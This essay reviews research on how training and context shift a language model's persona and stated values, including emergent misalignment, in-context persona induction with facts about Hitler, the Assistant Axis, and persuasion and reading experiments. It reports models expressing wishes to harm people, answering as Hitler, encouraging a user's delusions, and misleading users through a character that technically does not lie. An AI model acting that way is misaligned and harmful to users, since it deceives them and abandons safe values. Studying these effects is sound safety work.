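In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, every example was an answer about values, so a model could have matched the persona partly by continuing the pattern. Facts that aren't about values make a better test. Suppose a conversation reveals that the person answering grew up on a farm, keeps bees and goes to chapel on Sundays. A reader could guess some of her opinions on hunting or divorce, although she has mentioned neither. If stated values shift the way beliefs do, a model should do the same.

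### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, a February 2026 post on a research blog of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They argue that to predict novels, speeches and forum threads well, a network must model what the people in them know and want. Post-training starts from these characters and concentrates on the Assistant, whose traits are uncertain at first. Each training example makes the versions of the Assistant that would have given that answer more probable and the others less probable, much as each bean changed the cook's odds. A range of possible Assistants remains after post-training, and the context of a conversation can shift it further.

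Marks and colleagues don't claim that this idea is new. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argued that a network trained on documents by many authors can infer what the current document's author believes and wants, and use this to predict the text. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds described chatbots as playing characters, so that people could talk about a chatbot's beliefs and wishes without attributing them to the network.

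Much of the evidence comes from training. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security flaws into a user's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious. Writing insecure code is no sign of malice if the user explicitly asks for it, and when researchers added such requests to the same training examples, the general misalignment did not appear. The code was the same in both cases, so a habit of reproducing it can't explain the difference.

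In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang et al. (2026) compared a model's activations before and after training of this kind, using a tool that splits them into components that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They named the component that most strongly controlled the misalignment the toxic persona feature. According to Marks and colleagues, it also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests that the training strengthened a type of character the network could already represent. Marks and colleagues also cite work on activation directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Training, instructions and examples in the context can all move a model along the same directions, so the results about training may apply to context too.

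Marks and colleagues warn that this internal evidence may be one-sided, because components that survive from pretraining may be the easiest for current tools to interpret. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) question whether emergently misaligned models have one consistent persona.

It is also uncertain how much of an AI system's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. On one view, the network has no aims of its own and runs the character as an operating system runs a program. On the opposite view, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. Marks and colleagues describe an intermediate case with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training rewards the network for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics,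 it might learn to answer questions about them as Bob. Neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know the answers and Alice is never asked. The system still misleads its users, which a researcher who studied only the characters' values would miss.

### Harmless facts about a historical figure

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether facts with no moral content would change a model's values. They filled the context with short biographical questions and answers about Adolf Hitler that never gave his name. The answers covered things like his birthplace, favourite music and daily habits, and each was harmless and not enough to identify him on its own. They then asked either one of five questions about the speaker's identity or one of five on other subjects. An earlier version of the post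 lists these questions, which include what the model would do as ruler of the world and whom it would invite to dinner. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the model's answers from 0 to 100 for alignment, or how well they fit the values developers want.

In Llama 3.3 70B, the share of answers that identified the speaker as Hitler followed an S-curve as facts were added. It passed 50% at about six facts and was close to 100% by fifteen, and the log-odds equation from the previous section fitted it well. Llama's alignment score fell at the same time, to between 20 and 30 with 32 facts in the context. GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler in up to about 90% of its answers, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.

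These facts contain no political opinions to copy and no argument that might change what anyone wants. The model probably combined them into a guess about the speaker and answered as that speaker would. Berczi and colleagues found that three other sets of examples, about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds, had essentially no effect, even with 90 examples. They suggest that a shift requires a coherent character that the model learned well during pretraining.

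That explanation is incomplete. Marks and colleagues mention that a model trained to use archaic bird names may also say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. The bird names therefore do suggest a kind of speaker, but the model picks this up from training and not from context. If training examples and examples in context are evidence for the same hypothesis, the model weighs them very differently.

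Berczi and colleagues also tried to reverse the shift. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the facts about Hitler, then filled its context with answers an ordinary AI assistant would give. After two passes through the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time without these answers, and adding them restored 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, the figures were 99% and 14%. They suggest that enough training fixes the prior so firmly that context can no longer shift it.

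A Bayesian would expect most of this difference even if the counter-evidence were equally strong in both cases. Identity rates of 71% and 99% correspond to odds of about 2.4 to 1 and 99 to 1. If the loss of alignment is proportional to the identity rate, restoring 68% of the lost alignment means the rate fell from 71% to about 23%, so the counter-evidence divided the odds by about eight. Dividing 99 to 1 by the same factor leaves about 12 to 1, or 92%, which would restore only 7% of the lost alignment, somewhat less than the measured 14%.

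Some results fit the belief interpretation less well. The first four to eight counter-examples made the lightly trained model more likely to identify as Hitler, although their content was evidence against that identity. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format initially cued what the model had learned in training. A text's format can be evidence about its author, but here it temporarily had more influence than the answers' content.

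Format also had a strong effect in another experiment. The researchers put formatting marks around the facts about Hitler and mixed them with unmarked answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model answered marked questions as Hitler and stayed much closer to the Assistant on unmarked ones. When the researchers marked the assistant's answers instead, the effect reversed. A person who had acquired new desires would keep them when the formatting changed, so this looks more like an inference about which character answers which kind of question.

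The size of the effect on values is uncertain. Each score for a given number of facts comes from 100 answers to only five questions, each asked 20 times. Llama's average score fell from about 92 to 53 on these five questions, but only from about 91 to 74 in the same comparison on a broader set of 38. The scores also depend on a single language model's judgement.

Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended the experiment to nine personas and thirteen models. Identification passed 50% after 3 to 10 facts. Models adopted harmless characters completely with almost no misalignment, but when they adopted harmful characters, they gave those characters' typical views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. The direction of the shift therefore depends on whose personal details the model is given, so a long run of them doesn't simply weaken the Assistant's values. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, in *Emergent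 Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, had already produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions by putting narrow examples in the prompts of models from four families. But according to Kim and colleagues, the examples in earlier experiments of this kind demonstrated the bad behaviour itself, which made copying harder to rule out.

### Taking the name without the values

A reader of the LessWrong post tried a version of the experiment with 15 question-and-answer pairs in a single message. Llama 3.3 70B remarked that the user seemed to be piecing together someone's profile, and it discussed this person as someone else. Berczi replied that his group had seen the same thing. He wrote that models often realise the user wants them to take on a character and try to work out which one, so the effect is "largely role-play". If so, the context is evidence about what the user wants as well as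 about who is speaking. Berczi still sees a connection with the persona selection model, because the language model adopts the character and often its behaviour too.

*PersonaScope*, a June 2026 follow-up by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, measured identity and values separately. The researchers used four methods to turn GPT-4.1 into Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books: examples in its context, a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the context), and two kinds of fine-tuning. All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version that had only read examples refused to help, while the other three gave advice. The examples hardly moved Claude Haiku 4.5 from the Assistant persona, and even a system prompt had much less effect on it than on Llama.

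In these tests, models sometimes took on an identity without their values shifting, but their values never shifted unless they took on an identity. But the measure of values mostly records shifts towards harm, so a model that adopted the identity of the physicist Marie Curie and changed its views on religion would show no drift. Most scores come from eight samples per test item, judged by GPT-4.1. The results also depended heavily on how the questions were worded. When the researchers replaced leading questions with open ones, one measure of how often Voldemort defended his claims in character fell from 0.94 to 0.55.

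If the network had simply inferred that Voldemort was speaking, it should have given his opinions on journalists as well as his name. The refusal suggests that the speaker was still the Assistant, playing Voldemort while keeping its own limits.

### Where the Assistant weakens in long conversations

Conversations can also move a model away from the Assistant when nobody is trying to give it another character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for an internal marker of this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's average activations when it answered normally and when it was told to act as one of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or a trickster. They then subtracted the average for the characters from the average for normal answers, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

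A model's position on this axis appears to affect its behaviour. Models that Lu and colleagues steered away from the Assistant more readily claimed to be human or gave themselves new names. The researchers also steered two models towards the Assistant before post-training, which made them write more like therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The Assistant seems to build on human characters that the network learned in pretraining, as the persona selection model predicts.

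Lu and colleagues then had other language models simulate users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed within the Assistant's normal range when helping with coding and writing. They drifted steadily away from it when users talked through emotional problems as if in therapy, or pressed them about AI and self-awareness. In separate case studies, Qwen encouraged a user's delusions after drifting, and Llama supported a user's wish to leave the world behind.

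The user's latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that this message, rather than the model's previous position, matters most. By contrast, if the drift came from accumulating evidence about the speaker, a model should be harder to move after ten turns as a calm adviser than after one. The latest message reflects the conversation before it, so earlier turns may also matter, but the model's position on the axis seems to depend more on the user's current request than on any settled view of who is answering.

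In one conversation, the researchers told Qwen to act as a broker of illegal financial information, and its activations moved far from the Assistant. They moved back toward it as the user asked how-to questions. When the user then asked for help with a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, although it had consistently given unethical information earlier.

The axis measures how far a model is from the Assistant but does not identify which character has replaced it. The angel and demon characters are about equally far from the Assistant, although the demon gives more harmful answers. In one experiment, a model's position on the axis after its first answer correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it then answered a harmful question. None of the three models was among the most capable of its time, and none reasoned in writing before answering.

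### Inferring an attitude from one's own conduct

A model's own earlier answers are also facts about the speaker. In *Kernels of selfhood* (PNAS, 2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then measured its attitude towards him. The attitude moved in the direction of the essay, and it moved considerably more when the model had apparently been free to choose which essay to write.

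Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and disagree about its cause. In Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when they freely say something they don't believe, and reduce the discomfort by changing their attitude. Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 that no discomfort is necessary. In his self-perception theory, people partly learn their own attitudes by observing what they do, as an outsider would. A man who notices that he has volunteered at the library every Saturday for a year may conclude that he cares about it more than he had realised. He would have much less reason to think so if a court had ordered him to go.

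Bayes' rule explains why it matters whether writers choose which side to argue. Suppose 10% of writers admire a politician and that, given the choice, 90% of admirers and 10% of everyone else write a favourable essay. A favourable essay then multiplies the odds that its writer is an admirer by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. If everyone has to write a favourable essay, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The same reasoning applies to insecure code, which is evidence of malice only when nobody asked for it.

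Self-perception applies unusually literally to a language model, because the model has only the text in its context, whereas a person may also remember doubts they never wrote down. If an experimenter inserted an identical essay under the model's name, the model would give the same later answers, apart from chance. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the effect of having written the essay from the effect of seeing it attributed to the Assistant. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* similarly describes a pull towards self-consistency, in which models act on personas that match the behaviour in their context.

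A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the arguments or wording of a long, one-sided essay in favour of Putin might move the model's answers whoever wrote it. An experimenter could test this by showing the model the same essay under another person's name. Any shift that remained would come from the text, and the rest of the original shift would come from inference about the speaker. The effect of choice is harder to explain by the text alone, but GPT-4o's training data probably includes many descriptions of dissonance experiments, and the model could be reproducing the pattern they describe. Lehr and colleagues see a functional analogue of human selfhood in their result, although they leave the mechanism open. But an outside observer could infer the author's attitude in the same way, so the inference doesn't require a self.

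### A belief about the speaker and the speaker's desires

When context changes a model's stated values, belief and desire may both be involved, at different levels. A narrator recording an audiobook, for example, might come to a page of dialogue that doesn't name the speaker. At first she thinks it is the vicar and reads the lines gently. Then a phrase convinces her that it is the thief, and she switches to a greedy voice. Her belief about who is speaking has changed, but her own desires and those of the two characters have not.

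On this two-level argument, the network is in the narrator's position. Let *w* be the probability that a ruthless person is speaking and 1 − *w* the probability that it is the Assistant. If the ruthless person would say "Yes" to some question with probability *r* and the Assistant with probability *s*, then

*P*("Yes") = *w* × *r* + (1 − *w*) × *s*

With *r* = 80% and *s* = 5%, increasing *w* from 10% to 60% raises the chance of "Yes" from 12.5% to 50%. Evidence changes only *w*, not *r* or *s*, which represent what each character wants.

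The argument is therefore testable, because every question shares the same *w*. On a second question, the ruthless person might say "Yes" 60% of the time and the Assistant 20%. The same rise in *w* should then move the model's probability of "Yes" from 24% to 44%. If that probability rose to 60% instead, *w* would have to be 100% on that question and 60% on the other, so a single belief about which of the two is speaking could not explain both answers.

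GPT-4.1's results with the facts about Hitler are hard to explain with only two characters, the Assistant and Hitler. If its alignment score started near Llama's 92, and the Hitler character gave 90% of its answers, an overall score of 75 means that character's answers averaged about 73. Llama's Hitler character scored 20 to 30. The two models could represent Hitler very differently, but a third character, the Assistant imitating Hitler, seems a better explanation.

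The strongest support for two levels comes from a study of factual beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports tests of models given 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin. The researchers used statements that people of the time accepted but that are now known to be false, such as that an invisible ether carries light. To estimate what the network itself treated as true, they trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations. They scaled the probe's output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1.

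System prompts, Berczi and colleagues' method of supplying facts, and fine-tuning on answers in character all changed what the models said but changed this internal marker little. In Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning raised the old falsehoods by only 0.05 on the marker. When a challenger said that many experts disagreed, the fine-tuned models defended these falsehoods 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the persona believed. They often stayed in character while backing down. The network thus seems to retain a separate estimate of the facts when it answers as a character with different beliefs.

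Emergent misalignment had a deeper effect than role-play. In Llama, false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators moved up by 0.28, and the model defended false statements 56% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the network already contains, whereas the training that causes emergent misalignment partly reshapes the network's view of the world.

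The marker did move slightly during role-play, since the probe classified falsehoods as false less firmly when the persona would have believed them. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may track how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than whether the network believes it. Their result concerns facts. Repeating the test for values would require a marker of what the network represents as good, separate from what its current character approves of, and it isn't clear that networks have one.

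An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the two levels are not fully separate. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which the user promises a harmless task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails. A narrator merely predicting the text should expect heads and tails about equally often. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. It also favoured the side tied to the preferred task across 50 variants, in which the sides of the coin were also swapped. Before post-training, the same network usually gave each side about 50%.

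The Assistant's preferences influenced the prediction even though the Assistant was not speaking. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network may have acquired similar preferences of its own, that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the network writes, or that the network may have learned to predict stories in which events go the Assistant's way. Under any of these explanations, post-training does more than teach the network which character to predict.

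### Whether anyone holds the belief

In the two-level argument, the network has a belief about who is speaking, but critics can object that a network isn't the sort of thing that has beliefs. On many philosophical accounts, a belief guides its owner's actions towards what the owner wants. If the network only runs characters and wants nothing, its estimate of who is speaking isn't a belief in this sense. The character does want things, but it has learned nothing about who it is. Hitler doesn't become more confident that he is Hitler as the facts accumulate. The network's estimate changed, but the desires expressed as a result are the character's, so it would be misleading to say that the model changed its mind.

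There may also be no fact for the belief to be about. The narrator can be wrong about the thief because the novelist has decided who says the line, and each text in pretraining likewise had a real author. But when a chatbot writes its next answer, it isn't yet settled which character will give it. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to have chosen an object. If the player asks for the solution and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers just as well, because it had never chosen one.

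The characters a model plays may be too unstable to have the desires either. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what in a language model could count as an individual mind, reserves the word "persona" for a stable profile of dispositions that an observer could recognise again. It notes that many of the characters a model plays may not have one. For example, if a model playing Voldemort keeps the name but refuses to advise a tyrant, it is doubtful that the character has Voldemort's ambitions.

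A defender can reply that the argument needs only a modest sense of "belief". Sturgeon and colleagues use the word as shorthand for what probes and behaviour reveal, and cite Daniel Dennett's proposal that we may attribute beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict it. In this sense, the network has a belief about the speaker if its probabilities respond to evidence as such a belief would, whether or not anyone holds it in a fuller sense. The belief can also be right or wrong, because the biographical facts describe Hitler and not Churchill, whatever the chatbot writes next.

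With this reply, the Bayesian account remains usable but depends entirely on behaviour. If the values changed because the network identified a different speaker, evidence that the Assistant is speaking after all should restore them. A moral argument addressed to the new character might fail, because the character could understand the argument and still not care.

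## Argument, long reading and long conversation

An argument is supposed to give a model reasons to change its stated values. Worked examples and biographical facts give no such reasons, though they can indicate who is speaking. If stated values respond to reasons as beliefs do, a debate or a book of political philosophy should shift them, and better reasons should shift them further. Geng and colleagues tested both debate and reading and found large shifts, but it is hard to tell how much of the change was caused by reasons.

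### Ten rounds of debate and persuasion

For the moral questions, Geng and colleagues took 39 principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice* and had language models write 600 dilemmas in which such principles conflict. They kept 30 dilemmas for the commercial models and 30 for the open ones, choosing those on which the models they planned to pair gave opposite answers. They also took 30 safety queries from a collection of disguised requests for harmful help, choosing ones that one model would fulfil and the other refuse.

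Each pair talked for ten rounds. In a debate, both models argued for their own answers. In the persuasion conditions, one model tried to change the other's answer using a single assigned technique. The techniques were citing facts and research, telling stories about the people affected, citing support from respected leaders ("elite cues"), describing what most people accept ("norms"), and appealing to values the other model already held. The researchers then repeated the original question. They ran each conversation with three random seeds.

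| | GPT-5: changed choices | GPT-5: movement on the 100-point scale | Claude Sonnet 4: changed choices | Claude Sonnet 4: movement on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 29.2 | 24.9% | 19.1 |
| Information | 72.7% | 29.4 | 27.2% | 19.6 |
| Empathy | 65.7% | 27.0 | 29.3% | 14.8 |
| Elite cues | 64.4% | 31.4 | 15.1% | 13.5 |
| Norms | 62.9% | 32.7 | 22.4% | 16.0 |
| Values | 60.8% | 35.6 | 22.8% | 14.4 |

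GPT-5 changed its choice most often after hearing facts and research, as a believer should. But ranked by how far its agreement ratings moved, the five techniques came in almost the opposite order, with appeals to values first and information fourth. Perhaps information pushed many answers just past the midpoint, while appeals to values moved fewer answers much further. Either way, the results don't give a single ranking of the techniques to compare with the strength of the evidence. DeepSeek V3.1 changed its choice most often in plain debate (44.4%), and GPT-OSS-120B changed between 22.8% and 24.4% of its choices whatever the technique.

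The technique had a statistically significant effect on the choices of GPT-5 and Claude taken together (*p* = 0.004). The reported statistics match an analysis in which the three seeds were the only repeated units, so they are evidence that the differences recur when the same questions are rerun, but not that they would hold for other dilemmas.

GPT-5 changed its choices at least twice as often as Claude in every condition. GPT-5 may be more open to reasons, or it may give in more easily. Its partner was probably Claude, so Claude may also have argued better or had the easier side to defend.

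The safety queries make this last possibility more likely. One describes an imaginary law that permits gifts to public officials and asks for a detailed guide to giving them. Geng and colleagues explain that Claude often refused such requests, and its refusals tended to convince the other model that the request might be harmful. If GPT-5 then refused too, it may have learned that the request was a disguised question about bribery. It may also have become more cautious or just gone along with its partner. None of these is clearly a change of values. The published totals also combine the safety queries with the moral dilemmas.

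### Changes that repetition alone would produce

Geng and colleagues had no control condition in which a model answered the same question twice without a conversation in between. If a model gives its most common answer 85% of the time, two of its answers to the same question will differ about a quarter of the time. Claude changed 24.9% of its choices after a debate, so chance could in principle account for all of these changes. The study also used dilemmas that divided two models, which each model is likely to answer inconsistently even without a debate.

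The agreement scale has the same weakness, because the researchers count movement away from the starting side as positive. Suppose a model answers 80 three times out of four and 40 otherwise, averaging 70. After an answer of 80, its next answer is on average 10 points lower, and after an answer of 40, it is on average 30 points higher. Both count as positive, so the expected shift is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15 points, even though the model's answer probabilities haven't changed. Claude's measured shifts were between 13.5 and 19.6 points.

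Chance is a poorer explanation for GPT-5. If it answered with the same probabilities both times, its answers would differ at most half the time on average, but it changed between 55% and 73% of its choices. Chance could produce more changes than that limit if the researchers kept a dilemma because GPT-5 happened to give an unusual answer the first time, since it would then tend to return to its usual one. The comparison between techniques is more reliable. Chance should affect the same questions equally in every condition, but GPT-5 changed 18 percentage points more of its choices with the information technique than with debate. That difference must come mostly from what the other model wrote.

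### Reading fourteen political texts

In the reading experiment, Geng and colleagues had six models read texts of up to 80,000 words, seven conservative-leaning and seven progressive. They asked the models to summarize the parts that captured the spirit of each text, and did not try to persuade them. Before and after reading, the models chose between supporting and opposing statements on 51 questions of American policy, such as gun control, abortion and a ban on single-use plastics.

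On average, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4 18.4%, GPT-5 13.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 13.0%, DeepSeek V3.1 12.2% and GPT-OSS-120B 6.7%. The shifts were smaller, between 1.7% and 10.8%, when the models researched the same works on the web. Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the research software, which tends to collect short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

The averages hide large differences between texts:

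| Text | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Conservatism* (Roger Scruton) | 17.6% | 43.2% | 51.0% |
| *Mandate for Leadership 2025* | 31.4% | 25.5% | 51.0% |
| *The Conservative Mind* (Russell Kirk) | 21.5% | 41.2% | 47.1% |
| *On Being Conservative* (Michael Oakeshott) | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.5% |
| *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (Edmund Burke) | 2.0% | 15.7% | 19.6% |
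| *Capital*, volume I (Karl Marx) | 9.8% | 9.8% | 27.5% |
| *A Theory of Justice* (John Rawls) | 2.0% | 13.7% | 15.7% |
| *The Second Sex* (Simone de Beauvoir) | 5.9% | 7.9% | 13.7% |

AIhub's summary cites significance tests as a sign that the shifts are not noise. But for the reading experiment, the tests checked whether the average share of changed answers was greater than zero. A share can't be negative, so a model that changed its answers at random would also pass.

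The table gives better evidence. Random changes should be about equally common after every text, so they can hardly account for more than the smallest figure in each column. Of its 51 answers, GPT-5 changed one after Burke and one after Rawls, but 16 after *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a conservative policy programme, and chance can't explain those 16. For Grok, chance could account for at most about 14 of the 51 percentage points that followed Scruton's book, which leaves about 37.

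Geng and colleagues also found that the models' answers shifted towards the leaning of the text, which random changes would not do. Conservative texts had larger effects, which the researchers attribute to the models' starting positions, since a model that already gives mostly progressive answers has little room to move further that way. Grok's agreement ratings fit this explanation. After the seven progressive texts, Grok had changed 20% of its choices, but its average movement away from its starting side was −0.2 points. After the conservative texts, the average was 37 points. Some of the changes after progressive texts must have been small steps across the midpoint, or other answers must have moved the same distance in the opposite direction.

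Geng and colleagues gave four models the first 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of four works. The share of changed answers generally kept rising with length for the two conservative works, while with the two progressive ones a model usually shifted early or not at all. Accumulating evidence would produce the continued rise, but so would growing familiarity with a voice.

### Removing the relevant sentences

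Geng and colleagues tested whether the models were responding to arguments about the policies in question. For six of the texts and ten of the survey topics, they converted each sentence and topic into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists to find the sentences closest in meaning to each topic. They either replaced the 10, 50, 100 or 200 closest sentences with a placeholder or gave the model only those sentences.

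| Grok 4's changed answers | Conservative texts | Progressive texts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Without the 50 closest sentences | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| Without the 200 closest sentences | 90.0% | 53.4% |
| Only the 50 closest sentences | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Only the 200 closest sentences | 90.0% | 73.3% |

Removing the relevant sentences did not reliably reduce the shift. Geng and colleagues conclude that the models respond mainly to a text's broad framing, not to specific information in it. They add that the relevant sentences alone produce less change than the whole text. DeepSeek's results partly support this second claim, but it changed so few answers (16.7% after whole conservative texts and 10.0% after progressive ones) that the comparison means little. Grok's results contradict the claim, since fifty sentences had the same effect as a whole book.

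Either part of the text was enough by itself to shift Grok's answers. This is expected if the evidence was redundant and had already settled the matter. At about 20 words a sentence, 200 sentences make up 5% of an 80,000-word text. A cook who has drawn forty black beans would still be sure of her jar if she forgot two of them, which is also 5%. Grok changed 90% of its answers on these ten topics, far more than on the full set of 51, so the experiment left little room for a difference to appear.

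Each figure also comes from only 30 answers (three texts and ten topics), so a measured 90% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 74% to 97%. The method may also have removed the wrong sentences. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that it finds sentences on the same subject, which aren't necessarily the ones that bear on the question. Burke's defence of inherited institutions, for example, is a reason to keep an old monument, even though he never discusses Confederate statues.

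### Reasons, framing or the speaker

The models may have changed their answers because they found the books' reasons convincing. If so, those reasons must have been fairly general. Grok changed 24 of its 51 answers after reading Kirk's book, which first appeared in 1953, though many of the questions concern topics such as TikTok and stock buybacks. A human reader whom Kirk had convinced to distrust sweeping reform might also change his mind on matters Kirk never mentioned. On this version of the belief reading, a strong reply to Kirk's general argument should undo most of the changes at once.

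The framing explanation is that the text changes which considerations come to mind without adding any. Someone who has read about tradition for hours will probably think of tradition first when asked a question. This can happen without any change in their beliefs or desires. If this explanation is right, a one-line reminder of the opposing considerations should have a large effect relative to its content.

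The text is also evidence about who is speaking, because a model that has summarised the spirit of a conservative book has just written a page or more in a nearly conservative voice. Claude's results may reflect this. Its three largest shifts, on both the forced choice and the scale, followed the three works with "conservative" or "conservatism" in their titles, and the prompt included the title. Burke helped found conservatism, but his book, whose title doesn't mention it, had much less effect. Fourteen texts are too few to settle the point, and books with such titles also discuss conservatism more directly, which could explain the larger shifts.

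These explanations would be easy to test separately. An experimenter could swap the titles, so that Rawls's text appeared as *The Conservative Mind*. She could also use a book in which a critic quotes Scruton at length and answers him point by point. The text would then be partly in Scruton's voice, but the overall argument would be against him.

### Stated views and actions

Geng and colleagues measured both stated views and actions. In the persuasion conversations, stated views shifted within the first few rounds, while the change in actions kept increasing up to the tenth. A model that was updating on reasons might show this pattern if the opening rounds contained most of the new arguments and it worked out their implications in the later ones. But a change in actions might also take longer to show if the chosen tasks left more room for rules and precautions.

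The kind of persuasion had no measurable effect on actions. GPT-5 changed between 40.0% and 43.9% of its actions and Claude between 36.7% and 43.9%, and the differences between techniques were no larger than expected by chance (*p* = 0.98). Information was more persuasive than other techniques in shifting GPT-5's stated views, so if its actions depended on the same beliefs, information should have changed them more too. The rates hardly varied between techniques, or between two models that differed so much in their stated views. This suggests that much of the change came from instability in the measure, although the growth from round to round suggests that some of it did not.

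The same doubt applies to Gemini's actions, which changed in 23% to 33% of cases after each of the fourteen texts and in 18% to 32% after web research. Since the choice of text made so little difference, repeating the tasks without any text might have produced nearly as many changes. Grok's actions did depend on the text. The share that changed ranged from 10.3% after *The Second Sex* to 70.3% after *On Being Conservative*.

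After web research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated views and 9.9% of its actions. In its summary, AIhub interprets gaps like this as showing that a model can deny any change in its position while acting differently. The gaps could also arise because a sequence of tool calls, scored by another model, is harder to reproduce than a choice between two statements.

Companies have since released successors to the four commercial models in these experiments, but AIhub's March 2026 summary adds no results for newer ones. The summary suggests that more capable models often shift more. The original results are mixed, since GPT-5 shifted more than Claude Sonnet 4 under persuasion but less after reading.

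### Effects of persuasion on unrelated tasks

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuading a model on one subject would affect its work on another. They asked the model for its view on a controversial topic, such as whether to research large-scale interventions in the climate. They then gave it an argument for the opposite view and asked it to commit to that view, restate it in its own words and name a consideration it would apply in future. After eight unrelated exchanges, they asked for its view again.

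| Stance changed and stayed changed | GPT-4.1-nano | Mistral-Nemo-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with no persuasion tactic | 51.5% | 32.7% | 86.7% |
| Lowest of five tactics | 63.3% | 41.8% | 65.8% |
| Highest of five tactics | 69.4% | 45.9% | 80.6% |

The tactics included logical appeal, evidence and urgency. For GPT-4.1-nano, they raised the rate of stance change by 12 to 18 percentage points from a baseline of more than half. For Llama, every tactic changed stances less often than the baseline did. So the persuasive content explains only a small part of the changes. If the baseline conversations contained no opposing claim, these models' stances were extremely unstable, but if they still asked the model to commit to the opposite view, that request caused most of the changes. When a model restates a view in its own words, the restatement also becomes evidence in its context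 that it holds that view, as happened when GPT-4o wrote essays about Putin.

The new view survived eight distracting exchanges, but this is weaker evidence of a lasting change than it would be in a person, because the argument and the commitment were still in the context.

In the main experiment, GPT-4.1-nano then did a task unrelated to the argument. For example, after accepting that people should look after their own privacy online, it might have had to research ways to quit smoking. After persuasion, the model spent 56% longer on web research and covered 16.3% more websites than in the comparison condition. In programming tasks, it finished faster and made larger revisions. Models that changed their stated views more readily did not reliably show larger effects on later work.

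These effects are hard to interpret as belief or desire. An opinion about privacy is no evidence about how many websites to consult on smoking, and a new wish for privacy wouldn't make anyone visit more of them. The researchers compared persuasion with a neutral conversation of the same structure, so extra text in the context doesn't by itself explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that an argumentative exchange changes the model's working style. The study used a small model and only five claims, five programming problems and five research topics, but it shows that a model's behaviour can change after an argument without the model accepting the argument.

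### Drift that levels off

If long conversations keep supplying evidence, a model's answers should move steadily until the evidence is conclusive. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) looked for this steady movement and didn't find it. They measured how far models departed from an assigned goal rather than changes in values, but their account of how drift develops over time could apply to both.

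In one task, a model had to write exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user increasingly asked for a conversational style and personal anecdotes. In another, the model played a customer with a set goal, such as changing a flight. At each turn, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which was given the same conversation and the original goal. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B, it fluctuated around a level that depended on the model and did not keep growing.

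Dongre and colleagues explain this with a restoring force. If *D* is the current divergence, the average change by the next turn is

Δ*D* = *a* + *b* × *D*

When *b* is negative, the divergence tends to move toward a balance point at *D* = −*a*/*b*. With *a* = 10 and *b* = −0.5, for instance, the balance point is 20, so a divergence of 12 would rise by 4 to 16, then by 2 to 18, and so on. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers estimated a balance point of 20.4.

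However, a negative *b* is weak evidence of a force. Suppose the divergence varies randomly around 20, independently from turn to turn. A turn at 26 will on average be followed by a fall of 6, and a turn at 15 by a rise of 5, so the fitted *b* will be −1. A negative *b* could therefore come from a model that drifts and recovers or from one that never drifts. The measure would also not detect any shift that GPT-4.1 shared, because it compares two models given the same conversation.

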